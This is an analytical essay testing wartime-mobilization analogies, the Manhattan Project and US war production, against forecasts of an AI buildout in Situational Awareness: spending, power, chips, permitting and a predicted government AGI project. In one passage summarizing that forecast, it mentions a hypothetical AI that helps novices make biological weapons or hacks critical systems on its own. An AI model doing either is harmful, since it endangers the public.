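# Wartime Mobilization Analogies in Arguments for Rapid AI Buildouts, 2024–2026

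## What the United States mobilized in the Second World War, and what a comparison with AI can borrow

Between 2024 and 2026, several widely read AI scenarios, essays and policy proposals compared building advanced artificial intelligence with what the United States did in the Second World War. Some drew on the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. Others drew on war production in general, in which American factories turned out enormous numbers of aircraft, tanks and ships after 1940. Both kinds of argument are wartime analogies, which take something the country did in the war as evidence of what people can or should do with AI. The war is the standard example of mobilization, in which a government redirects money, factories, materials and workers to one urgent purpose.

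Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Companies have made AI models more capable partly by using more compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. They train the largest models on training clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips that work together on one model. A plan for AGI therefore soon involves building data centres for the clusters, power supplies for the data centres, and factories for the chips. This construction is the AI buildout. Its natural counterpart in the war is the munitions factory, and the natural counterpart of AGI is the atomic bomb.

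People used wartime analogies to argue for other projects before the AI debate began. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) found somebody calling for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. By then it often meant little more than a big government investment.

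### The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could break a uranium nucleus roughly in half. Each break released more neutrons, which might break further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that German scientists would use this to build a weapon. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to warn President Franklin Roosevelt of "extremely powerful bombs" and urge the government to support the research.

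Roosevelt took two months to see the man who carried the letter. He then appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on 21 October 1939 and moved slowly. Its first report led to $6,000 in funding in February 1940. According to the Energy Department's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), university scientists did most of the work in 1939 and 1940, and private foundations paid for most of it. Few of the scientists expected a weapon soon. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first working reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. The government spent about $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*, and the Army spent as much in six days of 1944.

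In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the head of the Carnegie research foundation in Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to create a national committee for defence research, which took over the uranium work. Bush was not enthusiastic about uranium, and in 1941 he asked the National Academy of Sciences whether it would be useful in the coming war. In May its panel answered that a bomb was possible at some unknown date, but certainly not before 1945. In July a second panel, asked to look at the engineering, could not promise any immediate applications.

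British scientists changed Bush's mind. Days after that second answer, he received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, which Britain had set up to study a nuclear weapon. Its members calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, would make an enormous explosion. They thought existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before starting production. A third academy panel broadly confirmed the British result in November, and on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK".

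Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that atomic bomb research received "an all-out status" shortly after December 1941. The hard part was making the explosive. Uranium-235 is less than 1% of natural uranium, and chemistry cannot separate it out. Plutonium, the alternative, hardly exists in nature and had to be bred in reactors that nobody had yet built. In May 1942 Bush's section leaders had four candidate methods and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four towards production at once.

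The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and on 17 September put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of it. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had put off buying, and had secured a higher priority rating for materials. In November the project's leaders dropped one method, the centrifuge, and took the other three to full scale without pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium works. Fermi's reactor in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the next day. Roosevelt approved the whole programme on 28 December.

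Heavy spending did not guarantee that the Manhattan Project would produce a bomb in time. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes serious trouble at every production site. One enrichment plant kept failing, another still lacked a workable filter for its gas, and the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were short of fuel. In April 1945 Groves reported that the plutonium bomb had fallen behind schedule and that he was planning around the uranium bomb. The Army tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August, killing many tens of thousands of people. Wellerstein thinks a few more months of delay could easily have meant that the war ended before a bomb was ready.

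How long the Manhattan Project took depends on the starting date. The first bomb test came almost six years after Einstein's letter, three and a half years after Roosevelt's note of January 1942, and about two and a half years after he approved the plants in December 1942. Gosling holds that no single decision created the project. Wellerstein reserves the name for the weapons-production programme of late 1942, because earlier dates blur research into production. Both the earlier and later dates are defensible, but an author who wants the project to look short will pick December 1942, which leaves out the three years of false starts before it.

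### What the bomb cost

Two published totals for the cost of the Manhattan Project roughly agree. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Spending of about $0.3 billion in 1946 would account for the difference.

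The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, meaning spending in its most expensive year divided by that year's national output, causes more confusion. The Congressional Research Service puts it at 0.4%, and many later texts repeat that number. But the investor Tunguz (2025), in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, gives 0.9% in a table of large American projects. His notes describe every entry as peak single-year spending, but the entry for the Manhattan Project is $36 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, so that is $2 billion in the money of the time, and the 0.9% figure therefore divides the cost of the entire project by the output of one year.

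Spending in a single year was less than half of that. Wellerstein's figure for 1944 is $2.5 million a day, or about $915 million for the year, which was 0.4% of a national output of roughly $220 billion. The Congressional Research Service's percentage is therefore right, and 0.4% is the number to use. However, a note to its table seems to give the wrong peak year, 1946. Brookings gives 1944, and the totals leave only about $0.3 billion for 1946, far too little for a peak.

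The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, a modest sum by the standards of the war. The United States spent about $3 billion on the B-29, the bomber that carried the bomb, and more than $6 billion on tanks. The project's demands on labour and materials were larger relative to the war effort. Wellerstein estimates that it used more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel production in 1943, and that its site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used about 1% of the country's electricity. Direct employment peaked at about 125,000.

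Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that the plants producing uranium-235 and plutonium accounted for about 80% of spending, and Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, for 4%. Nearly three-quarters of all spending went on building and equipping the system, and the rest on running it. In a comparison with AI, the closest counterpart to a data centre full of chips is therefore Oak Ridge, and picturing a new Manhattan Project as a room of brilliant researchers reverses the proportions.

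### War production

The atomic bomb project was a small part of a mobilization that took up more than a third of the economy. The table gives rounded figures for military spending by federal fiscal year and military aircraft output by calendar year.

| Year | Military spending, share of GDP | Military aircraft built |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | under 2% | 2,000 |
| 1940 | under 2% | 6,000 |
| 1941 | 6% | 19,000 |
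| 1942 | 18% | 48,000 |
| 1943 | 37% | 86,000 |
| 1944 | 38% | 96,000 |
| 1945 | 37–38% | 48,000 |

Tunguz also puts war spending in 1944 at 37.8% of GDP, although the dollar amounts in his notes, $63 billion of spending and $175 billion of output, come to 36%. By either figure, the war at its height took about ninety times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project did.

U.S. aircraft output tripled in 1941, mostly before Pearl Harbor. Britain and France had placed large orders by 1940, and in May of that year Roosevelt had called for 50,000 planes a year, which sounded absurd at the time. The surge of 1942 and 1943 therefore followed about two years of preparation and expansion. It also had limits, and by 1944 annual growth had slowed to little more than a tenth.

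Federal agencies financed roughly two-thirds of the new industrial plant built during the war. Companies hesitated to build factories that might stand idle afterward, so in August 1940 the government created the Defense Plant Corporation to take on that risk. It paid for factories, kept title to them, and leased them to private firms to run. A car or aircraft company could thus expand severalfold without risking its survival.

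Materials were the next constraint. In January 1942 Roosevelt set up the War Production Board to direct industry, under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive. Its basic tool was the priority rating. A supplier with two orders had to fill the one with the higher rating first, whatever the other customer offered to pay. But officials could issue more top ratings than there was steel to fill them, so from 1943 the board allotted steel, copper and aluminium by quantity to each military programme, and the programmes divided their share among contractors. The Manhattan Project also had to compete for materials, and the board gave it the highest priority only in March 1944.

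The board also decided what industry would stop making. In February 1942 the last civilian cars left the assembly lines, and for the rest of the war the car makers built aircraft, engines, tanks and trucks. Switching existing factories from civilian goods to other products in this way is called conversion. Not all war production came from converted factories, since Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run was a new building. But the halt in car production released labour, machine tools and managers on a scale that new construction could not have matched in the time, and it did so because the government forbade people to buy new cars they wanted.

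The AI debate might also have used the Office of Scientific Research and Development as a precedent. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that policymakers keep invoking the Manhattan Project, although this office was the broader wartime model. Bush ran it too, and the bomb began there as one of dozens of programmes. The office led research on weapons and medical treatments across the country, and it left behind many peacetime technologies. Fewer people call for another such office, perhaps because a portfolio of programmes is less dramatic than a race for a single weapon.

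### Five things to borrow

An analogy with "the war" can borrow at least five different features, and they do not come as a package.

The scale of spending is the easiest comparison to quote, but the figure varies by a factor of ninety depending on whether the author means the atomic bomb project or the whole war. The bomb project, at 0.4% of GDP, fits inside a normal federal budget. Spending 38% of GDP, as the whole war required, is impossible to hide and forces deep cuts in civilian consumption.

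The two precedents also provide different evidence about speed of growth. War production shows how fast output of a known product can rise once orders and plant are in place. The Manhattan Project shows how fast a large organization can turn a scientific possibility into a first working device, with no output until the last few weeks. The production record is therefore the relevant precedent for forecasts about robots or chips. The Manhattan Project is a closer match for forecasts about the arrival of AGI, but it produced only three bombs, too few to show much about growth in output.

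The mobilization also relied on central command. Bush reported directly to the President, and Groves ran the bomb project with a small committee above him. But private companies operated the plants: DuPont at Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide at Oak Ridge. The War Production Board likewise steered companies it did not own. Wellerstein draws the awkward lesson that central command sped up the bomb project partly by leaving out people who could have objected. Roosevelt approved the bomb without apparent advice from anyone outside Bush's channel, and the project might well have started later or never if more people had been consulted.

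Emergency legal powers produced much of the mobilization that people attribute to enthusiasm. Under the war powers acts of 1941 and 1942, the government could prioritize orders, ration materials and take property. The Manhattan Project sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford covered about 59,000 and 430,000 acres. Some of this authority still exists under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its orders ahead of others and expand the supply of critical goods. An author who borrows this feature for AI can therefore cite an existing statute.

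Secrecy was particular to the bomb project, since the government advertised its aircraft totals. Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. It also removed ordinary checks. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds. By April 1945, when the project had spent about $1.5 billion, Groves could list seven members of Congress who knew its general purpose. Officials turned away others who inquired, including Senator Harry Truman. Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union had spies well inside the project. Wellerstein notes that borrowing this feature is odd, because nobody could publicly call for the original Manhattan Project without being silenced by security officers.

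### Three tests

Three questions sort the stronger wartime analogies from the weaker ones.

1. **Does the author compare like quantities?** Tunguz's table shows how easily this goes wrong. He puts AI infrastructure spending at 1.6% of GDP in 2024. Taking that at face value, AI spending looks less than twice as large as the Manhattan Project beside his 0.9%, and four times as large beside the correct 0.4%. Translation into present money is another trap. Adjusted for inflation, the whole project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The same 0.4% of today's output, about $30 trillion, is roughly $120 billion for one year. Both numbers are honest, but the first says what the bomb cost and the second says how hard the country tried.

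2. **Do the conditions that produced the wartime result still hold?** The Congressional Research Service asked this about energy research, which politicians also wanted to run as a Manhattan Project. It looked for a threat that the public already took seriously, a single clear goal, and a government that would itself be the customer. The bomb had all three. Energy policy had several goals that pulled against each other, and its products had to sell to private buyers, so money alone could not reproduce the result.

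3. **Does the author count the unwelcome parts too?** Bush's estimate in December 1942 was $400 million by Wellerstein's account and $500 million by Gosling's, which makes the final bill four or five times too high. The purpose drifted as well. Scientists who had joined to deter a German bomb (Germany, it turned out, was not seriously building one) saw the weapon used on Japan, and officials never took up the objections that some of them raised. Wartime production had its own price in goods that civilians went without.

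How much each question matters depends on whether the author is making a prediction or a recommendation. Someone who predicts that governments will mobilize for AI may think it a terrible idea, and does not have to defend what happened at Hiroshima or in the appropriations committees. The prediction depends on conditions, including whether any president will face the pressure that Roosevelt faced in January 1942. It must also account for overruns and delays, because those affect what a mobilization would deliver. A recommendation can survive missing conditions if the author explains how the government would create them. But the author must fully answer the third question, because anyone who urges a country to repeat the effort is also proposing the means. Much of the trouble comes from switching between prediction and recommendation. The United States could almost certainly spend 0.4% of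 GDP on one AI project, because it spent that share on the bomb in 1944 while fighting a world war, but the 1944 accounts do not show whether it will or should.

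## Situational Awareness (2024) on spending, power and chips

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the race to build it would bring "a long-unseen mobilization of American industrial might". The chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" estimates the money, electricity and chips the race would require. In that chapter, private companies do nearly all the spending and the government mainly removes obstacles for them, though a later chapter predicts a government AGI project.

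### The forecast

The chapter is based on two tables, one for the largest training cluster and one for all AI investment. Their main columns are shown side by side below. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, the standard Nvidia AI chip of the time.

| Year | Largest cluster, H100-equivalents | Its power | Its cost | World AI investment in the year | AI power as a share of US generation |
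|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion | $8 trillion | 100% |

The cluster columns extrapolate from GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 on the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, drawing about 10 megawatts. Aschenbrenner assumed that the largest clusters were growing by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2, or tenfold every two years. He scaled power in proportion to compute, at roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

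*Situational Awareness* projects that total AI investment will grow more slowly than the largest cluster, rising a little over threefold from 2024 to 2026 and then doubling every year. The largest cluster's share of all AI power therefore rises from about 4% in 2026 to about 20% in 2030. For the forecast to hold, companies must keep spending more and also concentrate the spending in one place.

Situational Awareness predicts that AI revenue will justify the spending. Extrapolating a doubling every six months, it projects that one big technology company will reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. As an illustration, it cites the 350 million paid subscribers to Microsoft Office. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would take in about $140 billion a year. Beyond that level, the argument depends on AGI. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of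 dollars a year, so software that could do even a fraction of their work would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. The later rows of the table therefore depend on AI becoming able to replace many of those workers within a few years.

### Wars and booms as precedents

*Situational Awareness* acknowledges that investing $1 trillion a year by 2027 "seems outrageous", but it lists times when countries have spent on that scale.

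| Precedent | Kind of effort | Size given in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Wartime state programme | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
| Apollo, the Moon-landing programme | Peacetime state programme | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
| Borrowing in the world wars | War finance | US: over 20% of GDP in the first, over 60% in the second |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | Private boom | About 40% of a year's GDP over the decade |
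| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | Private boom | Nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars |
| Green energy transition | Public and private | "Many trillions" |
| China's investment rate | A whole economy | Over 40% of GDP a year for two decades |

*Situational Awareness* takes its Manhattan Project figure from the Congressional Research Service, and the figure is sound. But it gives the argument little support, because the paper puts $1 trillion of AI spending at about 3% of US GDP, seven or eight times the share that either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took. Those programmes show that a government can pay for a costly technical project without much strain, but they don't show whether anyone can spend several times more.

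Wartime borrowing was large enough to serve as a precedent, but it measures how the government paid for the war rather than what it bought. The 60% is the total borrowed over the whole war, or about 15% of GDP a year for four years, and it went on soldiers' pay and food as well as factories. The government could borrow so much because it could tax later, and because households with no new cars to buy had savings to put into war bonds. A technology company has neither advantage. The precedent therefore supports government funding of AI, which the chapter mentions only as a fallback.

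The private booms are closer to what *Situational Awareness* forecasts. Its railway figure, for which it cites a social media post by the physicist Michael Nielsen, averages about 4% of GDP a year, and private investors supplied the money in peacetime. The telecom boom was smaller, and *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts its peak at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, after which it collapsed and caused a mild recession in the United States. Railway shares had also crashed in the 1840s. The two booms are good evidence that investors will put several percent of national output into one technology without a war, and that they may stop before the builders are finished.

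China's investment rate covers housing, roads and every other kind of construction, so it indicates how much an economy can build in total but very little about a single industry. The green transition is a more similar kind of investment, but "many trillions" is too vague to test without a period or a country.

### From a share of GDP to a finished data centre

Even if the precedents show that a rich country can devote 3% of its output to one purpose, they do not show that it can build a particular thing by a particular date. A share of GDP measures how much a country gives up. If the makers of turbines or memory chips cannot expand, extra money raises their prices, and the share of GDP rises without adding computing power. The 38% of GDP that the United States spent at the height of the war depended on early orders, government-financed plants and a ban on new cars. Citing that figure for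 an AI buildout does not mean that those measures are in place.

The 3% figure also divides world investment of $1 trillion by American GDP. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that $581 billion of the roughly $1 trillion invested worldwide in 2026 will be in the United States, or 1.8% of US GDP. This correction helps Aschenbrenner's case, since it makes the national effort smaller than he thought. It also shows a dependence on foreign suppliers that a comparison with American war production obscures.

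The historical precedents in *Situational Awareness* support only its figure of $1 trillion a year, not the $8 trillion its table gives for 2030. Spending $8 trillion would take about 25% of today's US GDP, or about 7% of the world's. Goldman Sachs finds that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. Aschenbrenner seems to have noticed the gap. In a footnote, he writes that $10 trillion a year would become plausible if AGI greatly raised economic growth, and he compares it with investment in fast-growing countries. That may be right, but it is a prediction about AGI that the history of railways and war bonds does not independently support.

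### Gas wells and turbines

Aschenbrenner thought electricity was probably the tightest limit on the buildout. The 100 GW cluster alone would use about a fifth of US electricity generation, which had grown barely 5% in a decade. He proposed using natural gas to meet the demand and supported the proposal with calculations.

The Marcellus and Utica shales, around Pennsylvania, were producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Aschenbrenner calculated that this would fuel just under 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which also use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. He estimated that the 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each yielding about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. One rig drills about three wells a month, so the 40 rigs then working in the Marcellus would finish in ten months.

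His own ratios give a higher well count. If 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day runs 250 GW, then 100 GW takes 14.4 billion, or 1,440 wells. With ordinary, less efficient generators, it takes 24 billion, or 2,400 wells. His estimate of the drilling needed to maintain supply is much further off. He assumed that a well produces 20 billion cubic feet over its life and concluded that two new wells a month, less than one rig's work, would replace what the cluster burned. But even 1,200 wells at his rate produce 360 billion cubic feet a month, as much as 18 wells produce over their lives. Replacing that gas would take six rigs, or twelve with the less efficient generators.

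These mistakes do not change the conclusion that the United States has enough gas. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019, and 40 of them could drill even 2,400 wells in twenty months.

Building power plants is harder, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged. At a little under $1,000 per kilowatt, 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the price of the cluster, and he thought combined-cycle plants would take about two years to build. He was right that cost would not be the obstacle. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also finds that energy costs little compared with the hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. His two-year estimate looks much too low, since *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the essay's predictions, reports that lead times for the largest turbines have reached six years.

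His price per kilowatt came from plants that utilities had ordered at an ordinary pace, so it doesn't show what 100 GW would cost if one customer wanted it all at once. The federal Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reported that American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity of all kinds in 2026. A single 100 GW cluster would need more than that, and it would need the capacity to run day and night, which solar panels do not.

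### Chips

Aschenbrenner considered chips a smaller problem than power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and AI probably accounted for less than 10% of its leading-edge output in 2024. In principle, a full year of TSMC's leading-edge output could already equip the trillion-dollar cluster. He expected electricity to run short before chip-making capacity because close to half of leading-edge chips went into smartphones, which sit idle most of the day, while chips in data centres run near full power around the clock.

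The chapter's closest parallel to wartime conversion is moving TSMC's production from phones to AI. But in 1942 the US government ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars, whereas AI companies would have to outbid Apple for TSMC's capacity.

Diverting existing chip production to AI would not be enough for long, since Aschenbrenner expected AI to need several times TSMC's entire leading-edge capacity by 2030. TSMC had roughly doubled its revenue in five years and would have to expand at least twice as fast. He thought it would need dozens of large new plants, each costing about $20 billion and able to start processing 100,000 wafers a month. With memory, packaging and networking, the total cost could pass $1 trillion. In the nearer term, he expected shortages of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI chip and of the advanced packaging that joins the two.

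He suspected that the biggest obstacle might be that TSMC would not try to expand fast enough, because its managers expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year. The wartime measure most relevant to this problem is the Defense Plant Corporation, which relieved American manufacturers of the risk that new plants would sit idle, but the chapter proposes nothing like it. Copying it would be awkward anyway, because TSMC is Taiwanese and he wanted the new plants in Japan and South Korea, where construction goes better than in the United States.

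### "Entirely self-made" barriers

Aschenbrenner listed shortages of turbines, chip packaging and memory, but still wrote that the barriers to trillions of dollars of American data centres were "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments by the government and by Microsoft, Google and Amazon for ruling out gas. He also blamed permitting, state utility regulation, federal regulation of transmission lines, and reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that makes agencies study the environmental effects of projects they approve. He thought these rules together turned a few years' work into a decade or more.

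*Situational Awareness* therefore argues that companies should burn natural gas. Failing that, the government should exempt projects from environmental review, reform transmission permitting at the federal level, override utility regulation, and use federal authority to open up land and rights of way. The paper justifies this on national security grounds, arguing that companies unable to build at home would build in the Middle East, where a host government might seize the data centres or steal the models. It compares having chip factories abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, which a country can tolerate, and having AGI data centres abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

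Events since 2024 support part of this. The magazine Works in Progress describes the American problem as one of connecting to the grid rather than a shortage of energy. Grid operators must study each new plant or data centre before it connects, and they take applications first come, first served. The median wait for a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Legislators or regulators could change these queueing rules.

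Companies have also turned to natural gas, as *Situational Awareness* urged, and many now generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. OpenAI has an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing capacity, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts more than five hundred gas engines there. According to Ostrovsky, Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

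But "entirely" is wrong, because exempting projects from environmental review does not produce turbines or memory chips. Some of the rules are also useful. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near that data centre after the turbines were installed, reportedly without pollution controls. A grid study can be slow but may be the only way to learn whether a line will carry the load. How much of the delay is unnecessary is an empirical question, and Situational Awareness asserts an answer without evidence.

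His programme also conflicts with the wartime mobilization he invokes. The wartime government took control of industry, whereas he wants American business "unshackled" and federal authority used on states, utilities and landowners instead. British railways are a better precedent, because private companies built them but relied on Acts of Parliament that compelled landowners to sell.

### The 2026 rows against what exists

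The table forecasts that the largest cluster in 2026 will have about a million H100-equivalents, draw 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. In September the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 946 MW and $35.8 billion. By November the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken it in power, at about 1,037 MW according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The forecast, which multiplied the 2024 figures by ten, was very close to these estimates.

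The forecast in *Situational Awareness* was for training clusters, but the chips in a large data centre may not all work on one model. Three companies, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, use Colossus 2. The site shows that a company can put a gigawatt of chips in one place, which is most of what the forecast needed, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained a single model on all of them.

*Situational Awareness* underestimated AI spending. It forecast $500 billion worldwide, but Goldman Sachs estimates about $1 trillion, the level forecast for 2027. The American part of that estimate alone exceeds $500 billion, even though Goldman Sachs subtracts what the big cloud companies were already spending in 2022. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up capital spending plans of as much as $828 billion at five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft,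 Meta and SpaceX), though not all of that is for AI. Private companies did this spending, so the most successful part of the forecast did not depend on a wartime government.

Getting from $1 trillion to Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion in 2030 would take growth of about 68% a year. Spending is currently growing fast enough. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But most forecasters expect growth to slow. Goldman Sachs forecasts that US AI investment will rise from 1.8% of GDP to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, and Slok reports an analysts' consensus that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will stay at about 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029. One reason to take these forecasts seriously is that four of the five companies Quiroz-Gutierrez covers spent more on buildings and equipment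 in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Further doublings would depend on lenders and shareholders, who ended both the railway and the telecom booms.

The investment and chip figures in *Situational Awareness* are worldwide, so the 5% in the electricity row for 2026 most naturally means the world's AI demand as a share of American generation, or about 26 GW. This fits Ostrovsky's estimate that AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the 5% refers only to AI inside the United States, it is too high, because estimates for all American data centres, including those that do no AI work, range from 4% to 5% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, to BloombergNEF's 5.9%, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*.

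American power output is rising again, but modestly. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts total generation about 5% higher in 2026 than in 2024, which matches the growth *Situational Awareness* reported for the whole previous decade. Data centres and a hot summer contributed to the rise, and renewable sources supplied most of the extra power. *Situational Awareness* predicted that production would grow by tens of percent before 2030. The International Energy Agency expects demand to rise 2% a year from 2026 to 2030, with data centres responsible for about half, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). At that rate, output in 2030 would be roughly 13% above its 2024 level.

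The later projections in *Situational Awareness* already look out of reach on power. It projected a 10 GW cluster for 2028, but the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks for that year, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 GW. Companies may fall less far behind on compute, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, almost exactly the half an order of magnitude a year that *Situational Awareness* projected. Epoch AI also projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, which is over a third of the paper's 10 million on about a sixth of the power. *Situational Awareness* assumed a fixed kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which made the power problem look worse than it was.

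The gap is wider for 2030. EPRI expects all data centres to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by then, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's range is 9.5% to 15%, as Marshall reported in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026). Even if demand in the rest of the world matched the top of those ranges, the total would be about a third of US generation, while *Situational Awareness* projected 100%. Ostrovsky gets a higher figure by extending the recent trend. On that trend, by the end of the decade, training one frontier model could need 10 GW and all US AI data centres together could need 100 GW, which is as much as *Situational Awareness* projected for a single cluster.

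## Situational Awareness on a government AGI project

In Aschenbrenner's spending forecast, private companies do the building, but he did not expect them to stay in charge. In "The Project", a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. This would be a state-led AI project, a single national effort that a government starts or directs to build the most advanced AI. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

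### From consensus to a secure site

The forecast begins with AI models improving in large jumps and, by 2025 or 2026, beating people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close and that an intelligence explosion may follow, in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly become more capable. Around the same time, someone demonstrates an AI with a frightening ability, such as helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own. News that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American labs may add to the alarm.

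In Aschenbrenner's scenario, officials start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. They decide late, then move quickly. The leading labs merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred researchers move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar cluster is built at record speed. Aschenbrenner expected all this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, with superintelligence by 2030.

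*Situational Awareness* is vague about the project's legal form. In its forecast, the military might end up employing the researchers, but a more likely arrangement is a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing is a private company with a large government customer, so the loosest version of the forecast is much easier to fulfil than the version with a secret site in the desert.

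### What each parallel is for

Situational Awareness uses the Covid response of March 2020 as its model for how Washington comes to act on a threat. It recalls that almost nobody took the virus seriously in late February, and that within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The episode shows that official inaction this year is poor evidence about next year, but it is weaker evidence of what officials would do about AI once they were alarmed. Most of the Covid money replaced lost income, which takes a payment system, whereas an AGI project has to build something. Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, is a closer match, but the government ordered doses in advance from competing companies without merging them.

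Situational Awareness uses Szilard, the physicist behind Einstein's letter, to represent the few people who see early what is coming. Colleagues mocked his appeals for secrecy. In Aschenbrenner's telling, experiments then won over the sceptics, and the government acted once most scientists thought a bomb was near. This is slightly wrong, because it was the British calculation of how much uranium a bomb would need that persuaded Bush, and through him Roosevelt. Researchers can extend AI trend lines, but nobody can calculate how much compute a superintelligence would need, so the consensus Aschenbrenner expected may never become as firm as the one about the bomb. The example is also subject to selection bias, since people remember Szilard because he was right.

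Aschenbrenner uses Fermi's $6,000 and the British report to show that a slow start proves little. Fermi waited months for the money, worth about $135,000 today, and Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner also wrote that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and that the American uranium committee ignored its report for months. March is too early, because the British committee did not finish its report until July.

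The bigger difficulty with both stories is that companies are paying for AI themselves, so official delay has not held them up the way it held up the bomb. Nobody outside government would have paid for the bomb plants.

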